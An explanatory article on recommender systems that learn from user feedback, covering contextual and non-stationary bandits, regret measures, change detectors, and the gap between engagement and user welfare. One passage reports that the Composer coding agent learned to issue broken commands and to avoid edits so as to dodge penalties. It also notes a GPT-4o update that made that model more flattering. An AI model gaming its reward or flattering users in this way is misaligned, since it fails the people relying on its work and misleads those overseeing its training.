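# Deployed systems that learn from user feedback: changing preferences, engagement and user welfare

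## How deployed systems learn from their users, and three ways they can drift

Many online services learn from the people who use them. A news site, shop, social feed or chatbot records what its users click, watch, rate or come back to, and software uses those records to choose what to show next or how to answer. This works well as long as users keep wanting the same things and the records reflect what is good for them. Either condition can fail, and the two failures are easy to confuse because clicks can rise in both cases.

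### One news page and its loop

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked out how a news page with room for one lead story can learn from clicks, using the Today Module on Yahoo's front page as their case. When a reader arrives, the program looks up its data on her and on each story in the pool, then picks one to show her. It records a 1 if she clicks and a 0 if she doesn't. It then revises its estimate of how likely readers like her are to click that story, and uses the revised estimate for the next reader.

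The program doesn't learn whether the user might have clicked on a story it did not show, such as one about pensions. Statisticians call this kind of learner a *bandit*, after the slot machine. It repeatedly picks one option (an "arm"), observes the *reward* for that option only, and tries to maximize its total reward. Here the arms are stories and the reward is a click. A *contextual bandit* also uses information about the user or the situation before each choice, so it can show a teenager the story on music players and her grandfather the one on retirement plans. When Li and colleagues replayed more than 33 million logged events from Yahoo, their contextual learner collected 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

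Because unshown stories leave no trace, a bandit that always leads with its current favourite can be wrong forever. It has to spend some showings on stories that look worse, which is *exploration*. The crudest way is to give a small share of readers a story at random. A more economical rule adds to each story's estimated click rate $\hat\mu_{a,t}$ a margin $c_{a,t}$ for how uncertain that estimate still is, and shows the story with the highest sum:

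$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left(\hat\mu_{a,t} + c_{a,t}\right)$$

Suppose one story has a click rate of 5% after 10,000 showings, with a margin of error of 0.4 points, and a new story has a rate of 3% after only 100 showings, with a margin of 3.3 points. Adding each margin to its rate gives 5.4 and 6.3, so the system shows the new story. If the new story is dull, a few hundred more showings will shrink its margin enough that its total falls below the first story's.

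Systems that learn from user feedback are now ordinary publishing technology. Nearly half of the New York Times home page ran with help from algorithms in October 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), and the paper's team frequently uses a contextual bandit to rank stories there. In a 2019 talk, the Times data scientist Anna Coenen described the reward as clicks per showing (*Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*). Editors can override the algorithm by pinning a story to the top. They also secured a minimum number of showings for every story before the algorithm takes over, because they feared that less popular pieces would vanish. The guaranteed showings also serve as exploration, with the usual drawback that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, as Nieman Lab explains.

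### Measuring what the learner loses

The standard yardstick for a bandit is regret, the reward it lost compared with a rival that knew the best arm. If the rewards of the options change over time (a *non-stationary* setting, in the jargon), the rival has to be free to switch arms as well, and the loss becomes *dynamic regret*: the reward lost compared with always choosing the option that is best at that moment. Written out round by round, the definition in Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, is

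$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_a \mu_{a,t} - \mu_{a_t,t}\right)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu_{a,t}$ is the true average reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, $a_t$ is the arm the learner picked, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Three rounds with two made-up stories are enough to see it work.

| Round | Click rate of story A | Click rate of story B | Story shown | Loss |
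|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | B | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | A | 0.06 |

The dynamic regret is 0.12 clicks. Half of it comes from exploring in round 2, and half from round 3, when story A had gone stale but the learner had not yet detected the change. Showing A, the best single story, in every round would have earned 0.22 clicks against the learner's 0.16. Regret by this older measure is therefore only 0.06 clicks, which understates the loss caused by the change.

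Dynamic regret also has a flaw, because it can be large even when no learner could have done better. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes a bandit with one arm that pays 0.8 on average and another that pays either 0 or 1, decided by a fresh coin toss every round. A rival that knows each toss in advance averages 0.9 a round. A real learner can't foresee the tosses, so the best it can average is 0.8, and its dynamic regret grows by an average of 0.1 a round for as long as it runs.

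The unit of dynamic regret matters more here than its size. On a news page, that unit is clicks. Zero regret means the page showed every reader whatever she was most likely to click, but the formula doesn't measure whether she was glad of it afterwards.

### What counts as a reward

An *engagement signal* is recorded behaviour used as reward. The most familiar is the click, and others include dwell time (how long someone looks at an item), watch time, shares, replies, purchases, session length and return visits. *Dynamic Personalization Through Continuous Feedback Loops in Interactive AI Systems* (He, 2026) contrasts such implicit feedback, which takes no effort from users but is noisy, with explicit feedback such as ratings and corrections, which is clearer but annoys users if a system asks for it too often. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer collect explicit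 feedback.

Large feeds mix many signals. The trade publication PPC Land reported that, in January 2026, the social network X's ranking model predicted fifteen actions for each post and reader. These included likes, replies, reposts, clicks, shares, dwell time and new follows, and the negative signals "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. According to X's description of the code, a post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. In August, X also released the parameters that weigh the signals, as Business Standard reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

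A blogger's walk through the released code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of dwell time and minus 234 for a report. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular reader will act, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. In an invented example, a reader is predicted to like a post with probability 10%, reply with probability 1%, look at it for 20 seconds and report it with probability 0.01%. Those four terms give the post a score of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.023, or about 0.157. The large negative weight on reports mostly makes up for how rare they are.

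X keeps changing how its feed ranks posts. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced changes meant to end the feed's primary reliance on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Likes and replies still carried weights in December. According to one user's reading of the code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had meanwhile risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Developers can keep changing the reward in a deployed system, so a sudden change in what the feed shows may have nothing to do with its users.

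### Fast loops and slow loops

Li and colleagues' learner can revise its estimates after every click, but many systems store feedback in a log and retrain on it in batches. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit at the American retailer Target that chooses seven of eighteen recommendation carousels for product pages and orders them. Target retrains it once a day on data from a window of recent days. Chatbot developers usually use larger, less frequent batches. They collect ratings and conversations, then train, test and release a new version. A process like this produced the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model markedly more flattering.

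That gap has narrowed for some language models. The company Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and gather the data for the next training step, which it considers fast for the industry. Its coding agent Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers, can change every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The current version serves users, software turns their reactions into rewards, training adjusts the model's weights, and the new version is released if it passes a set of tests.

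A system that learns from its users creates a feedback loop, whether it updates every hour or every three months. The log used to train the next version contains users' reactions to what the current version showed them, but not to what it left out. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers, the next version will flatter more and collect more such ratings. Updating in batches lets engineers inspect a model before anyone uses it, but how useful that inspection is depends on whether their tests measure something other than the reward.

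### What users get out of it

*User welfare* means how well off the system leaves the user. No server log records it directly, and researchers approach it from three sides.

Researchers can ask users how satisfied they are in a survey after a session. These answers are easy to collect and close in time to the experience, but only some people respond, and a flattered user may be satisfied with bad advice. Researchers can also look at what people choose when they have time and information, such as the settings they pick for their own feed, or whether they would install the app again knowing how they came to use it. These considered choices are harder to collect, and the way a researcher frames the options can sway them. A third option is to wait for later outcomes, such as whether the student passed, the code still ran a month later or the buyer kept the shoes. Outcomes are the hardest evidence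 to dispute, but they take the longest to arrive and are affected by many things besides the system.

These measures can disagree with engagement signals and with one another. Many New York Times subscribers told researchers that they did not want personalised news, according to 2019 slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser. But when the newspaper let an algorithm run its features module in 2024, overall engagement rose. The subscribers may have misjudged what they would enjoy, or they may have had a reason, which clicks cannot show, for wanting the same front page as everyone else. We cannot tell which from the engagement figure alone.

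Companies tend to fill the gap with another engagement signal. In a live test of almost two weeks, Target's system raised the click rate on the web by 4.9% over a fixed layout. Rath and colleagues infer from a steady bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave immediately) that the model did not harm the user experience. This is weak evidence, since a shopper can stay, click and still buy something she regrets. Rath and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its designers want. But the designers want engagement and, in the longer run, sales, so even a perfect proxy for their goal would not measure welfare.

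### Three problems that look alike in the logs

**Preferences change by themselves.** *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that where people check in around New York depends on the time and day: offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings, gyms and churches on weekend mornings, and bars and home in the evening. Fashions also change, less predictably. The recommender doesn't cause these changes, but it has to keep up with them. Standard bandits do this badly because, as Huang and colleagues explain, once they settle on a favourite they rarely show the other options, so they are slow to notice when one of them improves. The remedies all make the learner forget. It can discount old data, keep only a sliding window of recent data, or restart when it detects a change.

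**The system changes users' preferences.** An *induced preference shift* is a change in what users want that is caused by the system's own choices. For example, a reader might at first click on 6% of stories about the town council and 7% of stories about a celebrity trial, so the page leads with the trial for a month. She gets to know the witnesses and loses track of the council's budget, and by the end she clicks on 3% of council stories and 12% of trial stories. The page's estimates may have been right every day, and its dynamic regret is close to zero. In the formula, $\mu_{a,t}$ now depends on the earlier picks $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$, but the maximum still compares only the options available in round $t$, given her preferences by then. The comparison leaves out what she would have clicked on if the page had led with the council that month.

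**The signal diverges from users' welfare even though their preferences stay the same.** Clicks are an imperfect measure of benefit. The New York Times acknowledges in an account of its own recommender that readers click on things they do not enjoy. Optimising for clicks widens this gap, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Composer's users wanted working code, but in two well-documented cases its training rewarded other behaviour. Its engineers at first discarded every training example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model could therefore avoid a penalty by issuing a broken command on a task it would probably fail, and training reinforced the habit. Later, because part of the reward depended on the model's edits, it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be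 penalised for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers, who were monitoring it, changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues take an optimistic view of such episodes. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Their argument depends on that condition. A programmer soon notices when an agent stops editing files, but someone who gets pleasant, bad advice about a quarrel with her sister may not notice for years, and meanwhile the system logs her thumbs-up.

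A learner that adapts quickly to changing tastes has no built-in protection against the other two problems. A *change detector*, a statistical test that raises an alarm when the average of a stream of observations seems to have shifted, might do so as the reader warms to the celebrity trial. After restarting, the page would learn her new tastes sooner and serve them more faithfully. With a bad proxy, there may be no change to detect, since rewards can hold steady or rise while users lose out, and a learner that restarts with the same reward will return to the same behaviour. A better reward does not help a learner notice when tastes change, as they do on Saturday.

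Researchers can seldom tell from a single feed's click logs which problem is at work. More clicks on trial coverage could mean that the whole town has become more interested in the trial, that the page has given readers a taste for such coverage, or that the headlines have become harder to resist while the stories are no more worth reading. Researchers need comparable readers whom the page did not steer to separate the town's own interest from the page's influence. They also need a measure of welfare that the system was not optimising, so that they can check whether the clicks benefit anyone.

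## Theory: learning when preferences change by themselves

Suppose an option has a click rate of 0.5 over 9,000 showings, then tastes shift and the rate drops to 0.3. A learner that averages the whole record needs 9,000 more showings before its estimate falls halfway, to 0.4. An average over the last 500 showings reaches 0.4 after 250, but it is noisier. Because each showing either gets a click or doesn't, an average of $n$ showings at a rate of 0.5 has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.005 for 9,000 showings and 0.022 for 500. If the true rates of two options differ by 0.02, a learner that compares 500-showing averages will rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time.

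The learner was still showing the option in this example, so the log recorded its falling rate. But if an option improves after the learner has stopped showing it, the log contains no sign of the improvement. Most of the theory of non-stationary bandits deals with these two problems, stale estimates and unseen improvements.

The theorems below all assume that the environment fixes the whole sequence of rewards before the learner's first choice, so nothing the learner shows can change it. Theorists call such an environment *oblivious*. The assumption fits readers who move on to a new fashion by themselves, but not a page that gives its readers a taste for celebrity trials.

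### The upper confidence bound rule

The news-page example added a margin for uncertainty to each story's click rate. The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, is a standard way to set that margin. In the version that Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse, the learner picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left(\bar X_t(a)+B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log t}{N_t(a)}}\right)$$

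where $\bar X_t(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has shown it, $B$ is the largest possible reward and $\xi$ is a constant. While the learner leaves an option out, its margin creeps up with $\log t$.

If rewards never change and the best option leads by a fixed amount, the number of wrong choices over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$, and no dependable method achieves a slower rate. But the same logarithm makes the rule slow to adapt when rewards do change. With $B=1$ and $\xi=0.5$, an option shown 100 times by round 10,000 has a margin of 0.215. If the option isn't shown for another 10,000 rounds, its margin rises only to 0.223, and it would not reach double the 0.215 until round $10^{16}$.

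Garivier and Moulines ran UCB on three options for 10,000 rounds. Option 1 gave a reward with probability 0.5 throughout, and option 2 with probability 0.3. Option 3's probability was 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB switched to option 3 quickly after it improved, because its uncertainty margin for that option was still wide. It then took a very long time to return to option 1. After 2,000 showings at 0.9, option 3 would need 8,000 more at 0.4 for its average reward to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

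*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) constructs problems that exploit this sluggishness with a single change in rewards. In one of them, every option gives zero reward for a long time, so UCB shows them all equally often and their margins shrink together. Then option 1 starts to give a reward of 1, and the others start to give a small reward. If UCB happens to try one of the others first, that option's average rises while the rest stay the same, and UCB keeps choosing it until the end of the run and never tries option 1 again. With two options and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives an expected loss of at least 458,000.

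A learner that averages all past rewards can still do badly even if it shows a random option in a fixed share of rounds. In another of their problems, the leading option gives a reward of 0.5 and a rival gives 0 until about halfway through, when the rival starts giving 1. The rival's average stays below 0.5 until it has been shown as many times since the change as before it. A larger share of random rounds brings in the new rewards sooner, but it also adds more zeros to the average before the change. Whatever the share, the worst-case loss is at least an eighth of the number of rounds.

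### Forgetting on purpose

*Discounted* UCB lets old rewards fade. A reward from $k$ rounds ago counts with weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1:

$$\bar X_t(\gamma,a)=\frac{1}{N_t(\gamma,a)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}X_s\,\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\},\qquad N_t(\gamma,a)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\}$$

The margin becomes $2B\sqrt{\xi\log n_t(\gamma)/N_t(\gamma,a)}$, where $n_t(\gamma)$ is the sum of all options' discounted counts. An option's discounted count decays while it is not chosen, so its margin widens fast enough that the algorithm chooses it again.

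*Sliding-window* UCB cuts the past off instead. It uses only the last $\tau$ rounds:

$$\bar X_t(\tau,a)=\frac{1}{N_t(\tau,a)}\sum_{s=t-\tau+1}^{t}X_s\,\mathbf 1\{a_s=a\},\qquad c_t(\tau,a)=B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log\min(t,\tau)}{N_t(\tau,a)}}$$

Here $N_t(\tau,a)$ counts the showings of option $a$ inside the window. Target's daily retraining on recent data has much the same effect.

Garivier and Moulines analyse both methods on *piecewise-stationary* problems, in which rewards stay fixed between sudden changes at unknown times. With $\Upsilon$ changes, the number of times sliding-window UCB shows a given option when it isn't the best is at most of order

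$$\frac{T\log\tau}{\tau}+\tau\,\Upsilon$$

plus a minor term. The second part is the stale period, up to $\tau$ rounds of misleading data after each change. The first is the cost of relearning, because in every stretch of $\tau$ rounds the learner has to check the weak options again, about $\log\tau$ times each. The best compromise is $\tau=2B\sqrt{T\log T/\Upsilon}$, which keeps the regret to order $\sqrt{\Upsilon T\log T}$. The discounted version comes out slightly worse, at $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}\log T$. For a million rounds, ten changes and rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended window is about 2,350 rounds.

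The designer has to know the number of rounds and changes in advance to choose that window. The guarantee also weakens if tastes keep changing at a steady rate $r$ per round. The bound on total loss then grows in proportion to $T$, like $T\sqrt{-r\log r}$, so the bound on average loss per round never falls to zero.

The bounds also contain a factor of $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest lead that the best option ever has. Mendelson and Tadmor study the case where this lead can be arbitrarily small. For any window length, sliding-window UCB with $K$ options then loses at least $\frac{1}{20}(K\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ or $T/20$, whichever is less, on some problem with at most one change. EXP3.S, an older randomised method that gives more weight to options that have done well, loses at most order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on the same class of problems. If the window is short, sliding-window UCB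 does badly on a problem with no change, because the lead is too small to detect from the data in the window. If the window is long, it does badly after a change, because it keeps choosing the wrong option until the old data drop out.

This is compatible with the earlier guarantee because Garivier and Moulines hold $\Delta$ fixed as $T$ grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor choose a smaller lead for a longer window. The new bound describes growth rates. For two options and a million rounds it is only about 1,500, so it is not very informative about the actual loss at that scale.

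*Thompson sampling* explores through random draws rather than a margin. For each option, it draws a plausible click rate from a probability distribution based on the option's record, then shows the option with the highest draw. Options with little data have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw. The sliding-window version uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. An option with $S$ clicks in $N$ showings during those rounds has the distribution $\text{Beta}(S+1,\,N-S+1)$.

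Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, correct an earlier analysis of this method, some steps of which were wrong, and extend it. They call a round learnable if, throughout the previous $\tau$ rounds, the true rate of the currently best option stayed above every rate that the others reached. The number of wrong showings of any option is at most of order

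$$|\mathcal F_\tau|+\frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta_\tau^2\,\tau}$$

where $\mathcal F_\tau$ is the set of unlearnable rounds and $\Delta_\tau$ is the smallest lead in the learnable ones. Each sudden change makes at most $\tau$ rounds unlearnable, and with a well-chosen window the regret is of order $\frac{1}{\Delta_\tau^2}\sqrt{\Upsilon T\ln T}$, which matches sliding-window UCB.

Their proof also covers more gradual changes. Rates may vary between breaks, provided the best option's lowest rate stays above every other option's highest rate. Rates may also drift continuously if the window is short enough. If no rate moves by more than $\sigma$ a round, the guarantee requires $2\sigma\tau<\Delta'$ in rounds where the options are at least $\Delta'$ apart, where $\tau$ is the window length. With gaps of 0.1 and a drift of at most 0.00001 a round, the window must be shorter than 5,000 rounds. In simulations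 with ten options and 50,000 rounds, Fiandri and colleagues found that the learner explored far too much with a window of about nine rounds, which is too short to include one showing of each option. The version for clicks did best with the window length that theory recommends, about 2,900 rounds.

### The price of being ready

A learner that forgets pays for it even when nothing changes, since it keeps checking options it had already ruled out. Garivier and Moulines prove that every learner faces some version of this cost. Take any learner and a problem without changes, and call its regret there $R$. If $R$ is small, the learner seldom shows the inferior options. Now cut the $T$ rounds into blocks. In at least one block the learner will hardly show the worst option at all. Alter the problem so that, in that block only, the worst option becomes the best. The learner sees almost the same data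 as before, makes almost the same choices and misses the episode. Its regret on some such altered problem is at least of order

$$\frac{T}{R}$$

For UCB, the loss $R$ when preferences stay fixed is of order $\log T$, so a single temporary change in preferences can cause a loss of order $T/\log T$. No learner can keep both losses below order $\sqrt T$.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the same kind of trade-off arises even without noise. An incumbent option always pays 1/2, and each challenger starts out paying $1/2-g$. At some unknown round, one challenger may jump to $1/2+g$ and stay there. The learner is given this setup in advance, and showing that challenger once after the jump is enough to reveal the change. The learner therefore only has to decide how often to show the challengers.

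Say there is one challenger, $g=0.1$ and the run lasts a million rounds. Looking once every 1,000 rounds on average costs about 100 in total if nothing ever changes. If the challenger does improve, the learner overlooks it for about 1,000 rounds, which costs another 100. Looking once every 100,000 rounds cuts the first cost to 1 and raises the second to about 10,000. Zhang proves that, up to a constant factor, no method gets a better exchange. With $n$ challengers and a regret of at most $r$ when nothing changes, the worst loss from one change is of order

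$$\min\left\{gT,\;\; g\sqrt{nT}+\frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\right\}$$

The learner therefore still needs *forced exploration*, even when its click rates for the stories on the page are very precise. Forced exploration means showing options on a schedule, regardless of how the learner ranks them, so that it can detect changes in them.

### Two measures of change

How much a well-tuned learner must lose depends on how much the rewards change, and there are two common ways to measure that. The simpler is to count the changes. With $L$ of them, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KLT}$, up to logarithmic factors. But a count treats a shift of 0.001 like a shift of 0.5, and under slow drift every round is a change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead put a cap, the *variation budget* $V$, on the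 total movement:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\left|\mu_{a,t+1}-\mu_{a,t}\right|\le V$$

They prove that every learner must lose at least order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on some problem within the budget. A method that restarts on a fixed schedule comes within a factor of this bound that depends only on the logarithm of $K$. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the loss.

The table turns these rates into an average loss per round for two options, leaving out constants and logarithms.

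| Amount of change | Regret rate | Loss per round, 10,000 rounds | Loss per round, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Ten changes | $\sqrt{KLT}$ | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| Total variation of 2 | $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.074 | 0.016 |

Running a hundred times longer cuts the loss per round tenfold in the first two rows, but less than fivefold in the third. Ten jumps of 0.2 add up to a total variation of 2, so they fit both the second and the third row. The third is worse because the same total variation also allows many smaller changes, which are harder to detect. The problem used to prove the lower bound splits a million rounds into about 126 stretches of 7,900 rounds, and in each stretch one of two options, chosen at random, has a rate 0.016 higher than the other. A learner that divides a stretch evenly between the two options can estimate the difference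 in their rates with a standard error of 0.011, so the lead is only beginning to stand out when the next stretch starts.

Part of that loss comes from noise. Zhang shows that with noise-free rewards and a known budget of at least 1, the rate falls to $\sqrt{KVT}$. For the million rounds in the last row, this lowers the figure from nearly 16,000 to 2,000.

### Changes that call for a different choice

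Both measures include changes that don't affect which option is best. If every story on a page loses a third of its clicks in August but the ranking stays the same, the number of changes and the total variation both rise, even though the page should keep showing the same stories. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents a method with regret of order $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of times the best option changes.

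Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, ignore even some of those. In their terms, an option stops being safe once its accumulated shortfall over some interval reaches a threshold:

$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\left(\max_{a'}\mu_{a',t}-\mu_{a,t}\right)\ge\sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)}$$

A *significant shift* happens when no option has stayed safe since the last such shift. With two options, if a newcomer overtakes the favourite by 0.1, the favourite stops being safe after about 200 rounds. If the lead is 0.01, that takes about 20,000 rounds. If the favourite recovers before then, the change doesn't count as a significant shift. This is reasonable, because a learner needs on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ observations to notice a lead of 0.1, and might notice it just as it disappears.

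Their method, META, needs no advance knowledge of the number or size of the shifts. It drops options that prove unsafe, occasionally replays the dropped ones, and restarts when no options are left. Because it tracks the gaps between options instead of each option's own rate, the August slump alone does not trigger a restart. With $\tilde L$ significant shifts, its regret is of order $\sqrt{(\tilde L+1)KT}$, up to logarithms, and it also achieves the variation-budget rate.

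The main theorem multiplies the rate by $\log^3T$, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds, so the guarantee is larger than the most any learner could lose. A refinement in the same paper reduces the factor to roughly 40 for two options. Because META has to be ready for changes, its guarantee is still of order $\sqrt{KT}$ when nothing changes, far above UCB's $\log T$.

### What counts as non-stationary

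Liu and colleagues dispute an assumption behind all these results, that there is a fact about when a reward rate has changed. In their bandit, one option pays 0.8 on average and the other pays 0 or 1 on a fresh coin toss. If we take the outcome of each toss as the second option's rate, that rate changes in about half of all rounds. If we instead say that the option pays 1 with probability one half, the rate never changes. Under the usual definition, the bandit is non-stationary on the first description and stationary on the second, even though the rewards are identical and no learner could tell the two descriptions apart.

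On the first description, total variation grows by about half a point per round, so the variation-budget theory allows a loss proportional to $T$. Counting significant shifts doesn't help either. No learner can do better than to show the 0.8 option every time, but that option falls short of the better outcome by 0.1 a round on average, so it repeatedly stops being safe, each time within roughly 200 rounds.

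The label also affects design. Liu and colleagues vary the example so that a new toss happens in each round only with probability $q$. When $q$ is small, a reward of 1 makes another 1 likely, so the learner should choose the same option again, but when $q$ is close to 1, the reward gives almost no information about the next one. Several versions of Thompson sampling for changing rewards nevertheless show the coin-toss option with probability at least $0.5q$. When $q$ is near 1, they show it in at least about half of all rounds and lose an average of 0.3 in reward each time.

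Their own definition depends only on what a learner could observe. A bandit is stationary if, for any fixed sequence of choices, the distribution of the rewards does not depend on when the learner makes those choices. By this definition the coin-toss bandit is stationary, and two bandits that give every learner the same experience are always classified the same way. A reader who clicks on football every Saturday and ignores it the rest of the week is non-stationary under either definition, and a page can learn her habit.

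## Theory: detecting a change and restarting

Sliding-window and discounting methods discard old clicks even when nothing has changed. A detect-and-restart method keeps all its clicks until a statistical test suggests that some option's click rate has changed, then discards them and starts learning again. When changes are rare, this avoids most of the relearning that a short window requires. Changes are hard to detect, however, because clicks are noisy and the learner rarely shows some options.

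### Three parts

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration to an ordinary bandit built for click rates that never change. They call the method DAL, and describe it in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*.

1. Before the run, choose a set of test options whose rewards will reveal any change that matters. With a handful of stories, the set contains all of them.
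2. Show each test option once and add its reward to that option's own history.
3. After each addition, run the change detector on that history.
4. If the detector raises an alarm, erase all the histories, replace the bandit with a fresh copy and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, let the bandit choose for a set number of rounds, then go back to step 2.

Each cycle lasts $\lceil N/\alpha_k\rceil$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of test options and $\alpha_k$ is the share of rounds that go to forced exploration after $k-1$ restarts. With two options and a share of 2%, a cycle has two forced rounds and 98 ordinary ones.

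The bandit learns only from the rounds in which it chose the option, so forced exploration pauses its learning but doesn't otherwise affect it. Its existing regret guarantee therefore still applies to each stretch between restarts. The detector can also use the rewards from the bandit's own choices. Gerogiannis and colleagues do this in their experiments with a finite set of options, and these rewards often reveal a change before a forced cycle is complete.

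A large catalogue doesn't always need a large test set. If a linear formula in ten features predicts the reward of every article, ten suitably different articles are enough, because any change in the formula that affects the catalogue must alter the expected reward of at least one of them. A shop page like Target's, which shows seven of eighteen carousels, needs three forced layouts to cover them all, provided it logs clicks on each carousel separately. Contexts increase the amount of testing, because the detector generally needs a separate history for every pair of context and test option. Ten kinds of reader and twenty stories make 200 histories, and those for the rarest kind of reader accumulate data slowly.

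### The generalised likelihood ratio test

Suppose an option's history contains $n$ showings. Perhaps one click rate fits all of them, or perhaps one rate fits the first $s$ showings and another fits the rest. The *generalised likelihood ratio* test, or GLR test, measures how much better the second explanation fits, at whichever split makes the improvement largest. For clicks, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use the statistic

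$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

where $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the click rate from showing $i$ to showing $j$. The function $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ measures how badly a true rate of $y$ explains an observed rate of $x$. It is zero when the two are equal and grows roughly with the square of the difference. In the practical version, the test raises an alarm when

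$$G_n\ge\ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the false-alarm level, the intended probability that the test ever raises an alarm when the rate never changes. The threshold rises with $n$ because a longer history has more splits where random variation can look like a change.

DAL's experiments use $\delta=1/\sqrt T$, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 rounds. Suppose an option has been shown 5,000 times with a click rate of 0.10, and the rate then rises to 0.30. After 123 new showings, the click rate over all showings is 0.1048. The old showings contribute $5{,}000\times0.000125\approx0.6$ to the statistic and the new ones contribute $123\times0.1433\approx17.6$. The total of 18.25 just exceeds the threshold of 18.22. The same calculation gives these figures for smaller changes.

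| Click rate after the change | New showings before an alarm | Rounds, if the option appears once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 123 | 12,300 |
| 0.20 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 0.15 | 2,350 | 235,000 |

The table assumes that observed click rates match the true ones. In practice, random variation makes alarms come earlier or later. Halving the size of the change makes detection take four or five times as long. If an option appears only once in 100 rounds, detecting the rise to 0.15 would take several times longer than the whole run of 50,000 rounds.

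The detector also needs enough data from before the change. With only 50 earlier showings, the statistic for a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 can't exceed 5.8, no matter how many new showings follow, because 50 showings at 0.10 are weak evidence against a constant rate of 0.30. The threshold is already above 11 at the first new showing, so the detector never raises an alarm.

The practical threshold has not been proved to limit false alarms. Besson and colleagues prove that a higher threshold keeps the probability of a false alarm below $\delta$, but they recommend the lower one because the higher one seemed too cautious in simulations. With the higher threshold, the first figure in the table would rise from 123 to about 400. Trying every split is also slow, since each new click on an option that has been shown 5,000 times requires 5,000 comparisons. Checking only some of the splits preserves the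 false-alarm guarantee but may delay detection slightly.

### Doing without the smallest change

Older detectors need to know in advance how small a change can be. CUSUM-UCB, by Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, takes the average $\hat u$ of an option's first $M$ showings as a baseline. It then keeps one running total for rises and another for falls. The total for rises starts at zero and follows

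$$g_k=\max(0,\;g_{k-1}+y_k-\hat u-\varepsilon)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if showing $k$ gets a click and 0 if it doesn't. The detector raises an alarm when either total reaches a threshold.

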